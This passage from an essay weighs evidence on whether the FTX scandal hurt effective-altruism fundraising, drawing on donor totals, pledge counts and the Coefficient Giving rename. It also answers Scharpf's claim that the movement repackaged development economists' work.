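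Evidence about donors is thinner. The 2023 Forum post collected impressions from people raising money for organisations connected to Effective Ventures. A couple of large donors had become more cautious about paying to expand the movement, and a few others were giving more to make up for the loss of FTX's money. The post's best guess was that fundraising had hardly suffered for particular causes but had suffered mildly to moderately for the movement itself. If so, donors distinguished between the movement and the charities it recommends. But fundraisers hear mostly from donors who have stayed in touch, so their impressions may understate the damage.

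The totals since then look healthy, but they don't show whether the scandal put off small donors. Moore's total for giving based on cost-effectiveness rose by about two-thirds in 2025, and GiveWell expects to roughly double its own grants in 2026. Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors were unlikely to be put off by a scandal they had followed from the inside. With a few very rich people giving so much, the totals could rise even if thousands of small donors stopped giving.

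Pledges should be a better guide to ordinary donors. But Giving What We Can's count of people who have taken its pledge is a running total, so it would keep rising even if half as many people joined each year. The number of new pledges per year and the share of people who pledged in earlier years and still give would be more informative. To separate the effect of FTX from a general decline in giving, researchers would also need to compare these figures with donations to charities with no link to effective altruism.

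Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 was probably not another case of somebody dropping the effective altruism label. The old name didn't mention effective altruism either, and the change came three years after FTX collapsed. Only 4% of Americans claimed to recognise the old name, so there was little public reputation to escape. The funder still compares causes by how much good an extra dollar can do.

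Other organisations used similar methods before the term "effective altruism" existed. Scharpf, an economist who founded a social enterprise in Rwanda, argues that effective altruists took credit for work by development economists. Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee pioneered the use of randomised trials to test anti-poverty programmes, work that won them a Nobel Prize in 2019. Duflo and Banerjee helped set up J-PAL, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 2003, four years before GiveWell began. Scharpf says that she and her classmates studied malaria nets and deworming in Africa a few years later, and that the movement's early charity evaluators then repackaged such findings for technology donors.

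She is right about who produced the evidence. But a donor can't learn from a trial of malaria nets which charity to choose, or whether to give a tenth of their income. GiveWell and Giving What We Can depended on the economists but did different work: GiveWell compared charities that could use the money and persuaded people to fund them, and Giving What We Can asked people to give the tenth.

Scharpf also accuses Silicon Valley of using effective altruism to excuse reckless ways of getting rich, with FTX's Bankman-Fried as her main example. Yet she wants donors to give more weight to evidence. She tells Anthropic's new billionaires to learn from development economists, which would lead them to many of the same trials that GiveWell relies on.
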